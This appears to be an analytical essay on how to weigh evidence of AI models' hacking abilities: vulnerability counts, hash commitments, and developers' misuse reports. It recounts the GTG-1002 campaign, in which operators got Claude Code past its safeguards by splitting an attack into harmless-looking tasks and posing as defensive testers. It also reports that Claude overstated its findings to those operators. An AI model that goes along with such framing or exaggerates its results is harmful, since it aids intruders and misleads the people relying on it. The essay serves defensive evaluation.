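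One answer to this argument is that a test can be good evidence of low risk even if it is poor evidence of high risk. If a model cannot do something after testers have tried hard to make it succeed, attackers' motives hardly matter. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) organises cyber tests around this idea. The developer lists the ways a model could cause serious harm, derives test tasks from each, and argues from the results that the model lacks the necessary abilities. The developer's argument fails if the tasks leave out something attackers need, so Lukošiūtė and Swanda's point about choosing the right tasks still applies. It also fails once a model passes the tests. For Astra, OpenAI has to argue that its safeguards will prevent misuse, which capability scores cannot establish.

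Another answer is that records of adoption and damage arrive after release, while the developer has to decide before it. The phishing figures could show in 2024 that the fears of 2022 had been exaggerated, but nobody had those figures when making the decision in 2022. SaferAI's expert estimates are one way to fill this gap, but they are much less certain than test scores.

The models have also changed since Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote. Their case study found that chat assistants usually answered hackers' technical questions but were only moderately accurate. They judged the risk moderate, partly because the help gave attackers little practical advantage. Newer models carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. This affects the cost, scale and required skill of attacks, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda said would drive adoption. Their framework would therefore probably give a higher risk estimate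 today, though it would still need evidence that criminals can get access to these models and use them undetected.

Evaluators have followed one of their recommendations by including economic measures. According to Mathur, AISI put the median cost of a successful Zero Energy run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An analyst can compare these figures with what a criminal group pays people for similar work. The figures don't include the cost of first getting into the network or of avoiding a security team, both of which AISI says remain barriers.

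CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, recommends that evaluators identify which obstacle a model removes, how much faster or easier that makes an attack, what people still have to do themselves, and whether defenders gain the same ability. AISI's report on Mythos Preview comes fairly close to doing this. It concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, and that the tests cannot show whether it could attack well-defended ones. This conclusion is narrower than a Critical rating, and readers can trace it to the published results.

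## Software flaws found by AI that cannot yet be described

The most convincing evidence that a model can hack is a working attack on an unpatched flaw in current software. If the flaw was previously unknown, memorised answers cannot explain the result, and the target is as well defended as those real attackers face. Developers also have the strongest reason to keep this evidence secret. A developer will usually have decided what to do with the model long before maintainers fix the flaw and users install the fix. Until then, outsiders mostly get a count of flaws, which the developer can inflate without lying by including suspected flaws, duplicates, or bugs that no attacker could reach.

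### The April claims for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model generally. Instead, it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access so that they can find and fix flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major browser, and that Anthropic knew of thousands more of high or critical severity. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so the post describes only a handful.

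One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another, a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain file servers. The model found the FreeBSD bug and wrote the exploit with no human help after the first prompt.

The method is public in some detail. The team put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and prompted the model to find a vulnerability, starting each copy of the model on a different file. Another copy then judged whether each report was real and important. For OpenBSD, about a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed.

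They also used old flaws as a substitute for the ones they could not discuss. They gave the model 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 as potentially exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of those. The post includes two of these exploits in full because patches had been available for over a year. The weakness of this substitute is that the model may remember old flaws, and in a few cases it referred to walkthroughs that others had already published.

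Some of the most useful details are failures and limits. After several thousand scans, the model had failed to exploit any of the Linux kernel flaws that could be triggered remotely, and all its successful Linux exploits required an account on the machine. In a test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, it wrote 181 working exploits, compared with two in several hundred attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, but the test setup lacked the browser's sandbox. Disclosing these limits did Anthropic very little harm and helps readers judge how far to trust the larger claims.

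For memory errors, false positives were rare because a standard tool detects illegal memory access automatically. Mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login check that an attacker can skip, have no equivalent test. Contractors therefore reviewed reports by hand before Anthropic sent them out. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the first 198 reports. Anthropic used this sample to estimate that it held over a thousand critical flaws, but the sample was not random because Anthropic had sent the contractors the most serious reports first.

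### Publishing a hash in place of the flaw

To let people check some of its claims later, Anthropic published more than a dozen cryptographic hashes of undisclosed flaws and exploits in the April post. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard function computes from a file. A commitment of this kind normally works as follows:

1. The finder writes up the flaw in a file, ideally with the exploit.
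2. The finder adds a long random string to the file.
3. The finder computes the hash of the whole file and publishes only the hash.
4. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainer.
5. After the fix, the finder publishes the file, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file, so publishing the hash does not help attackers. The finder also cannot swap in a different file later, because finding two files with the same hash is too hard. The April hashes are 224 bits long, so the best general method for finding such a pair would need about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, attempts.

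The random string prevents attackers from guessing the file's contents. Suppose an attacker knows that each file follows a fixed form and lists one of 1,000 programs, one of 100 places in the code and one of 20 types of bug. There are then only two million possible files, and an attacker with a laptop could quickly hash them all to find the match. Including a random 128-bit string in the file would make this as hopeless as guessing a modern encryption key.

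In May, Anthropic opened a public ledger of hashes for its open-source findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists no separate field for a random string in the ledger's records. The records do contain an identifier, a creation time and free text, and an attacker would have to guess all of it exactly to match a hash. This is probably safe, but adding a random string would remove the doubt with very little effort.

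A commitment proves that the publisher had a particular file when it published the hash. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that, until the commitment is opened, the file could be empty. Even an opened commitment doesn't prove that the flaw is severe or that nobody else had found it, and it doesn't show what the search cost or how many attempts failed.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026), a ledger entry about a flaw in a data compression library, shows how little a valid commitment can contain. The committed record, which the company revealed in August, has a title, a one-sentence description and two severity ratings, both "high". The fields for the faulty code's location, the technical details, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the exploit are empty. According to the attached report, nobody had yet reproduced the flaw by running the program. By Anthropic's timeline, the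 maintainer received the report and released a patch on 27 March, but the commitment dates from 9 April. By then, anyone who had read the patch could have written the description, so the hash does not prove that Anthropic found the flaw first, though it may well have.

The commitment dates on Anthropic's dashboard come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash (Anthropic, 2026). An outsider can therefore rely only on the first day someone else could have saved a copy. The hashes in the April post have more reliable dates because Anthropic published them with the claims they support. It promised to replace each of these hashes with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. The ledger uses a longer hash and a different file format, so opening a ledger entry does not fulfil an April commitment.

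A dishonest developer could also publish hashes of a hundred guesses and reveal only the ones that turned out to be right. The ledger guards against this by keeping every hash, including those of findings that Anthropic has withdrawn or marked as duplicates. But it had 7,349 entries in November, when Anthropic counted 37,966 suspected flaws, so most failures would never appear in it. Anthropic could fix this by adding a hash of every suspected flaw before anyone reviews it. This would reveal only the total number of suspected flaws, which Anthropic already publishes.

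### What became of the Glasswing findings

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that these scans found 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and six outside security firms had assessed 1,752 of those.

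techAU's *Anthropic advises software developers to shorten patch cycles* (2026) reports that 90.6% of the assessed flaws were real, but only 62.4% were really high or critical. That leaves about 1,590 real flaws and 1,090 serious ones. The close agreement on severity in the first 198 reports had not lasted. Anthropic's claim to have found "thousands" of serious flaws was still plausible, though, since 62.4% of 6,202 is about 3,900.

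The largest totals came in October. Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scans had found another 5,500 by October. Help Net Security reports that more than 33,000 of these were rated critical or high, and that Anthropic considers the totals too low because they cover only some of the partners. These figures are the hardest to check because the partners presumably did the verifying themselves, and a company that repairs its own internal software has no need to tell anyone. Without the share of flaws patched, the false positive rate or a definition of "verified", the 129,000 figure is mainly evidence that large companies found the model useful.

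Much more is public about the open-source scans. The dashboard gives these figures for 2 November, covering Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the suspected flaws they reviewed, but they reviewed only a sixth of the total and prioritized the most serious. The confirmed flaws include duplicates and some that maintainers will probably never fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, some because the maintainers had asked for unfiltered results.

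Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, has audited these figures since April. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. This gap is his most damaging evidence, because maintainers know best how people use their software. He also found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

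His November audit, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is less fair. He compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". The 217 are the flaws marked as fixed in the public ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 patches. Anthropic should explain this discrepancy, which has existed since at least September. But most of the 37,966 are suspected flaws that nobody has reported to a maintainer, so no maintainer could have fixed them in response. About 12% of the reported flaws have been patched.

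Garrity also treats the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic waited. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a second copy of one of its own findings, and marks a finding as withdrawn if somebody else already knew about it. The duplicates therefore show that Anthropic's earlier counts were too high, and it lowered three of its totals in November to correct this. The 419 withdrawn findings are a better place to look for flaws that others found first.

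The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have provided a rare test of unscreened reports. They published 34, of which they had assessed 25. They confirmed six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and rejected the other 19. This doesn't contradict the 94.2%, because nobody had screened these reports and people have already searched curl's code unusually thoroughly. But it suggests that a maintainer who receives unscreened reports may spend most of the review time on false alarms.

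Anthropic replies that it cannot review flaws as fast as its models find them. In October it called itself "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It launched a scanner that maintainers can request for their own projects, and they sort the results themselves. This speeds up reporting but shifts much of the checking to volunteers.

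### OpenAI's Linux and Firefox findings

OpenAI's November announcement for GPT-6 Cyber reported how many suspected flaws it had discarded. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (2026) describes five stages: finding a suspected flaw, reproducing it on a running system, testing whether an attacker could exploit it, writing a patch, and human review. OpenAI found 2,308 suspected flaws in the Linux kernel and reproduced 1,724 of them. It then built 1,169 exploits and merged those that attacked the same flaw, which left 948.

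The merging makes the 948 a much better number than a raw count of exploits. However, all 948 let an attacker take full control of a machine only if they can already run code on it, so none of them is a way in from outside. Since 588 were previously unknown, the other 360 had presumably been found before, so they show that the model can exploit flaws but not that it can discover them.

The search cost about $1.21 million, or roughly $1,300 for each exploitable flaw, according to Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux* (2026). Ten days after OpenAI sent its 304 critical findings to the kernel's maintainers, they had fixed 61 and had patches waiting for another 43, together about a third. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), however, cites a report that the owners had patched everything. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused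 AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as writing a few days after the launch that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

Firefox is the better-verified case, because Mozilla rated the flaws itself and had fixed more than 60 of the 81. OpenAI also gave Mozilla reproducible tests and found that 30 known Firefox issues were more serious than previously thought, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The count of 81 includes only accepted flaws, so it cannot be used to calculate a false positive rate unless OpenAI or Mozilla also discloses how many reports Mozilla rejected.

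| | Glasswing partners' systems | Anthropic's open-source scans | OpenAI, Linux | OpenAI, Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 129,000 | 6,009 confirmed | 948 exploitable | 81 high severity |
| Who verified it | Presumably the partners | Six outside firms | OpenAI | Mozilla |
| False positives | Not reported | 5.8% of those reviewed | 25% of suspected flaws not reproduced | Not reported |
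| Patched | Not reported | 629 of 5,087 reported | 61 of 304 reported, after ten days | More than 60 |
| Published | Totals | 733 advisory identifiers issued, some still private; details after a deadline | Totals; fixes as they reach the kernel | Totals; fixes as Mozilla ships them |

The false positive figures are not comparable. Anthropic's outside firms looked at findings that had already passed a check by the model, while OpenAI's 25% comes from an earlier stage and includes real flaws that its system failed to trigger.

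### Whether the danger was overstated

People who took the Mythos claims seriously could point to software makers' results with the model. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 after an audit with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as a comparable scan with an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, found about 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and reported fewer false alarms than from human testers. The newsletter Resilient Cyber called the May results the first large-scale confirmation that finding flaws was becoming almost free while fixing them still depended on people.

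Garrity suspected the launch was a marketing campaign because it came with so little evidence. By November he had traced 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known flaws) to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited only two of them. The small share is reasonable evidence against claims of a flood of new flaws. The low number of attacks is weaker evidence, because flaws are reported privately so that they can be fixed before criminals use them. Anthropic was worried about attackers using a similar model to find flaws themselves, which these figures cannot measure.

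Other critics doubted that Mythos Preview was special. State of AI reported that AISLE, a security company, had replicated the discovery results with older, cheaper models that anyone could use, and concluded that the real change in 2026 was in writing exploits. Anthropic largely agrees. Carlini and colleagues advised defenders without access to Mythos Preview to start with public models, which they called "extremely competent" at finding flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explained that their main concern had been the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. Replicating the discovery results therefore counters some of the publicity but not the central claim, which is about exploits. A proper replication is also demanding. Testers have to give a model the whole program, because pointing it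 to the faulty code removes most of the difficulty, and they have to report its false alarms on sound code.

The best comparisons of how well models write exploits come from their developers. One is the Firefox test in April. In the other, OpenAI ran its Linux process with two models, and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws compared with 948 for GPT-6 Cyber. Because both models used the same process, most of the difference comes from the model. Neither comparison is independent, although results from AISI's cyber range independently support a large improvement in Mythos Preview.

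Competitors caught up quickly. Anthropic had expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) already questioned that estimate in early May. In June, OpenAI disclosed flaws that its models had found in OpenBSD, Chrome and Safari. SiliconANGLE (2026) also reports that two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers demonstrate working attacks, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5. Five of the six registered Firefox entries withdrew, probably because several teams had built their attacks on that flaw. If so, the flaw was exploitable, but GPT-5.5 was not the first to find it.

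Later disclosures have confirmed a good part of the April post. Anthropic's dashboard now lists the FreeBSD flaw, which was missing when Garrity examined the ledger in June for *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. It also lists two Linux flaws that let an ordinary user take over a machine, and a flaw in Firecracker, software that separates cloud customers from one another. The Firecracker flaw appears to match one that Carlini and colleagues had described without naming the product.

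The most alarming example is a web page that could give an attacker write access to the kernel of a visitor's operating system by exploiting several flaws in sequence. It is harder to confirm because each flaw gets its own patch and CVE, so even a complete list of fixes would not show that the model had combined them. Anthropic can show this only by opening its cryptographic commitment to the exploit itself.

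Some evidence of ability can be published without such a delay. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. It could give these details because neither attack affects any system in use, and cryptographers can check the mathematics themselves.

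### Who gets to check

Only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in early May, so most defenders could neither use the model nor test Anthropic's claims about it. Complaints about restricted access continued into November, when some researchers said that the limits on OpenAI's tier for defenders left them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

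Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. In August it made a successor, Claude Mythos 5, available through its security product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source software (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). OpenAI says it will extend GPT-6 Cyber to all approved Daybreak Red customers and is using some of its own computing power to find and patch open-source flaws for free.

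Wider access helps defenders more than it helps outsiders verify the claims, because customers rarely publish what a model got wrong in their code. Open-source maintainers are more likely to publish these errors, since they usually work in public. If a few dozen projects requested scans and published every report and their verdict on it once it was safe, as curl has begun to do, outsiders could calculate a false positive rate without relying on the developer.

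## Reports of misuse observed by developers

Capability tests and newly found software flaws show what a model could do for an attacker, but most evidence of what attackers actually do with models comes from developers, who can see their users' requests. Developers publish some of this evidence in threat reports, which describe accounts they have banned and operations they have disrupted. These reports cover people misusing models, which is a different problem from models exceeding their instructions.

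### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

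The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A person entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were doing defensive testing. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data, mostly using ordinary open-source tools. People approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to exploitation.

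Anthropic's most quoted claim is that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. It inferred this from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. That pace shows that a program was sending the requests, but not how much the human decisions mattered. Anthropic also did not define what it was counting. In one of its two detailed examples, Claude works for 1–4 hours and a person for 2–10 minutes. In the other, Claude works for 2–6 hours and a person for 5–20 minutes. Measured by time, the human share in these examples is between 1% and 14%, while Anthropic puts it at 10–20% of total effort.

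Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had done it. He estimated that without AI, the operation would have needed a team of about ten. That estimate is a better guide to uplift than the 80–90% figure, although he did not explain how he reached it.

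Anthropic disclosed that Claude often exaggerated its findings, claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Security researchers complained mainly about the lack of indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders recognise a known attack. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that Anthropic's report contained none, that existing detections already covered the techniques, and that defenders could not act on any of it. The Stack quoted a consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". An article archived by the AI Incident Database said Anthropic had not answered technical questions from the news site BleepingComputer. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10–17% and noted that Anthropic had not explained its attribution, which no government agency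 had publicly confirmed.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks the AI had sped up, where it had failed and how often people had stepped in. Anthropic could have published much of this safely. For example, a count of how often the operators rejected Claude's results would have helped outsiders judge the 80–90% claim and given attackers almost no help.

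The case for publishing indicators is less clear. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had signed information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. The bans had already alerted the group, so secrecy could mainly hide which servers and files defenders had identified. If Beaumont is right that existing detections catch the tools, companies also needed new indicators less than the complaints suggest. But without the indicators, a company outside the agreements could not check whether this group had been in its network.

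Klein also gave some reasons for the attribution, but said he could not disclose everything. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and it mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off.

The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue now has an entry for the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*. It lists the group's techniques in a form that security software can read and notes how the group used Claude for them. Defenders can compare this list with the attacks they can detect. The entry cites Anthropic's own report, so it does not independently confirm Anthropic's claims.

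### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. It does not give the total number of accounts Anthropic banned, so readers cannot tell whether 832 is most of them or a small fraction. The sample probably over-represents people who used Claude heavily or whom investigators studied closely, because someone who asked for one phishing email leaves little to map.

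The team summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 recorded actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact.

The score adds its components, whereas the usual formula for expected harm multiplies them. Guru and colleagues chose addition because multiplying would give a case a total score of zero if any component were zero, even if the case deserved attention. One of their examples is a beginner who accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. The beginner has no malicious intent, but the developer still needs to know that its model provided so much help. Another is a criminal who has built malware but has no known victims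 yet.

Adding the components can give the same score to cases that call for very different responses. In an invented example where the three components have equal weight and each runs from 0 to 100, the beginner scores 0 for threat, 90 for the model's contribution and 80 for potential impact, which averages 57. A criminal who scores 60, 60 and 50 also averages 57. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A risk model therefore cannot use the score as the chance of success.

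Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. It helped 67% of them develop malware, but only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The number of techniques a person used and their technical skill were only weakly related to risk, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.28. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. In the team's view, it differed from those accounts because its framework let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another, and ATT&CK has no category for that.

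Guru and colleagues' main finding is that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They also concluded that the number of attackers using AI was growing, but this does not follow from the rising share, because the total could have stayed the same or fallen.

The finding about lateral movement may also be partly circular. Guru and colleagues say that lateral movement, password theft and web shells (hidden scripts for controlling a server) carry the highest risk weights in their scoring. If those weights feed into the account scores, people who do these things will score higher almost by definition. When the team tested technical skill, it guarded against this problem by first removing skill from the score.

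Press coverage sometimes claimed more than the data supported. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* is mostly a careful summary, but its headline implies that the attacks worked. The study reports what people asked Claude to do and how worrying those requests were, but not how often low-skill attackers succeeded.

Outsiders have still found uses for the results. Verizon included 11 months of the data in its 2026 report on data breaches, and Anthropic put the full mapping online as an interactive tool. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) examined the results for the security company Vectra AI in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, and pointed out that attackers still use AI mostly on their own machines, where the victim's security team cannot see it. Defenders can use the technique counts to decide which later stages of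 an attack to watch for, but they cannot check the mapping without the account summaries. Anthropic could release a few dozen summaries, with names and working code removed, and let outside analysts map them independently. If the analysts often disagreed, the figure of 482 techniques would be less reliable than it looks.

### What a rise in detected cases can mean

A developer's reports include only the misuse it finds and decides to publish. In this invented example, three different changes produce the same increase in published cases.

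| | Accounts misusing the model | Share detected | Share of those published | Published cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 20% | 50% | 100 |
| More misuse | 1,500 | 20% | 50% | 150 |
| Better detection | 1,000 | 30% | 50% | 150 |
| Broader reporting rule | 1,000 | 20% | 75% | 150 |
| Less misuse, with better detection and a broader rule | 800 | 30% | 75% | 180 |

In the last row, misuse falls by a fifth while the published count rises by 80%.

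Percentages can mislead in the same way. Suppose 200 higher-risk and 800 low-risk accounts misuse a model in each half of a year. In the first half, the developer catches 40 of the higher-risk accounts (20%) and 80 of the low-risk ones (10%), so a third of the detected accounts are higher-risk. It then improves its detection of hands-on attacks and catches 100 of the higher-risk accounts (50%) but still only 80 of the low-risk ones, so the higher-risk share rises to 56%. These shares almost exactly match Anthropic's published percentages, although users' behaviour in this example did not change.

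Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The timing supports this, since Anthropic said in November 2025 that it had improved its cyber classifiers in response to GTG-1002, which it had discovered near the start of the study's second half. But for detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic's chance of catching a higher-risk account would have had to increase about two and a half times relative to its chance of catching a low-risk one, which is a large change for six months. The team also saw more requests for work inside networks. Attackers may have been changing their habits, but better detection of such work would produce the same pattern.

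Anthropic could compare misuse in the two halves of the year more reliably by running one fixed version of its detector on both and publishing the two counts. It could also review a random sample of accounts each year under the same rules. If one account in 1,000 misused the model, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 cases, give or take 20, which is precise enough to reveal a 50% rise. Either result would be safe to publish, although reviewing accounts at random raises privacy problems.

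The types of misuse that appear in OpenAI's reports depend on which cases it chooses to include. Its October 2025 report included several groups that used ChatGPT to develop malware or phishing. The contents page of its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, lists scams, the targeting of individuals and influence operations, but no malware case. This does not mean that criminals had stopped asking ChatGPT for help with malware. OpenAI also does not always disclose how many accounts it has banned. It gave no number when it described Russian and Iranian influence operations in October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

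### The 2026 reports and the dispute over uplift

In September 2026, Anthropic published much more of what critics of the GTG-1002 report had asked for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 and has sections of indicators for several groups, including server addresses and domains. The broadcaster WDBO reports that it also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts. Anthropic warns that the cases are the most notable and novel ones it found and "aren't typical misuse". Four of the cyber cases give a sense of the range:

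- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and rebuilt the malware until they no longer did.
- Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, ran an automated search for flaws in network equipment. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.
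- Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters looked for passwords and keys that developers had left in their software. One of them searched 1.8 million Android apps.
- A single French-speaking activist tracked 42 political and related targets and got inside at least 14, using only stolen keys to pay for the AI.

The Russian case has some outside support, because Microsoft had published a report in July on the same method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi. For most of the other cases, readers have only Anthropic's account. Anthropic selected both the activist's case and the earlier GTG-1002 case for being remarkable, so the activist's higher success rate (14 out of 42, compared with a handful out of 30) does not show that attackers have improved.

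Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. It credits their safeguards with making harmful cyber work much harder. That is plausible, but Anthropic may also have found nothing because fewer people had access to Mythos or because a group escaped detection.

Anthropic concludes that unsophisticated attackers can now carry out sophisticated attacks. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had described a much smaller change. It had disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024 and found that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities. In a case involving Russian-speaking malware developers, it found no evidence that its models had given them anything unavailable from public sources. In another case, involving phishing and scripts, it said the users mainly wanted "incremental efficiency".

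Part of the difference comes from what each company counts as help. OpenAI asked whether its models provided new capabilities, while Anthropic looks at speed, scale and depth. By Anthropic's standard, a criminal who attacks ten companies in the time one used to take has gained a great deal, even with old techniques. Anthropic says that none of the operations relied on an entirely new technique and that the change is in the cost of labour. OpenAI's findings are therefore weak evidence that uplift was small, and they predate a year of improvement in the models.

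Anthropic's evidence also has a gap, because the company rarely reports how long the same attack would have taken without AI. Skilled criminals sometimes worked quickly before AI, so readers need their times to judge whether a breach that took two or three hours was fast.

Google sees both the prompts sent to Gemini and the damage from attacks, so it can check whether a request led to an attack, which Anthropic and OpenAI usually cannot do alone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) combines data from Gemini with Google's own research and with investigations by Mandiant, its incident response business. It describes a move towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Google also identified, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its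 discovery may have prevented that.

### Evidence from outside the developers

Cybercrime forums provide evidence that does not depend on developers detecting misuse. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* summarises a study in which Dupont and colleagues analysed criminals' conversations about AI from January to July 2025. The criminals debated which models to use and were generally sceptical that AI helped much with attacks.

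This seems to contradict Anthropic's findings, but the conversations overlap mainly with the first half of the 832-account study, when most of the accounts were still low risk. They ended before the reported rise and before GTG-1002, so they cannot confirm or refute either. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that the forum study is probably out of date. Forum posts are also imperfect evidence because many are uninformed, sellers exaggerate poor tools, and the most capable attackers rarely discuss their methods there. Repeating the study on the same forums with the same method would be a useful check on the developers' claims.

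Investigators can also look for AI at the victim's end. Some malware contacts a language model during an attack, and an attacker who works implausibly fast may be using an agent. Occasionally the evidence is much better, as when the company Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and found the instructions and project files for Claude Code. But victims and the companies they hire hold most of this evidence. The essay cites a US Justice Department finding that people report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement, and many investigations never go far enough to establish whether AI was involved.

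A developer's evidence sometimes overlaps with an outside investigator's. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Korean-language accounts whose indicators matched some of those in a public report by the security company Trellix on phishing against foreign embassies in South Korea. Trellix had seen the attacks, and OpenAI had seen requests for help with malware. The overlap makes the case more convincing than one that rests on a single company's word, and readers could see it without either company publishing its raw logs.

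### When attackers use models nobody monitors

Developers' logs are the most detailed source on how attackers use AI, but they may become less informative if attackers switch to running models on their own computers, where developers can't see the requests. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, attackers will probably leave monitored services if open-weight models become comparably cost-effective, if safeguards on closed models become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models.

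The number of attackers a developer catches can fall even when the total number of attackers stays the same. Suppose 1,000 attackers use a closed model and its developer catches 20% of them, or 200. If 600 switch to open-weight models, the developer catches 20% of the remaining 400, or 80. This drop may make its safeguards look more successful than before.

Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones on AISI's cyber tests, and several groups in Anthropic's September report used attack frameworks that anyone can download. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers may also use different developers' models at different stages of an operation, so each developer sees only part of it.

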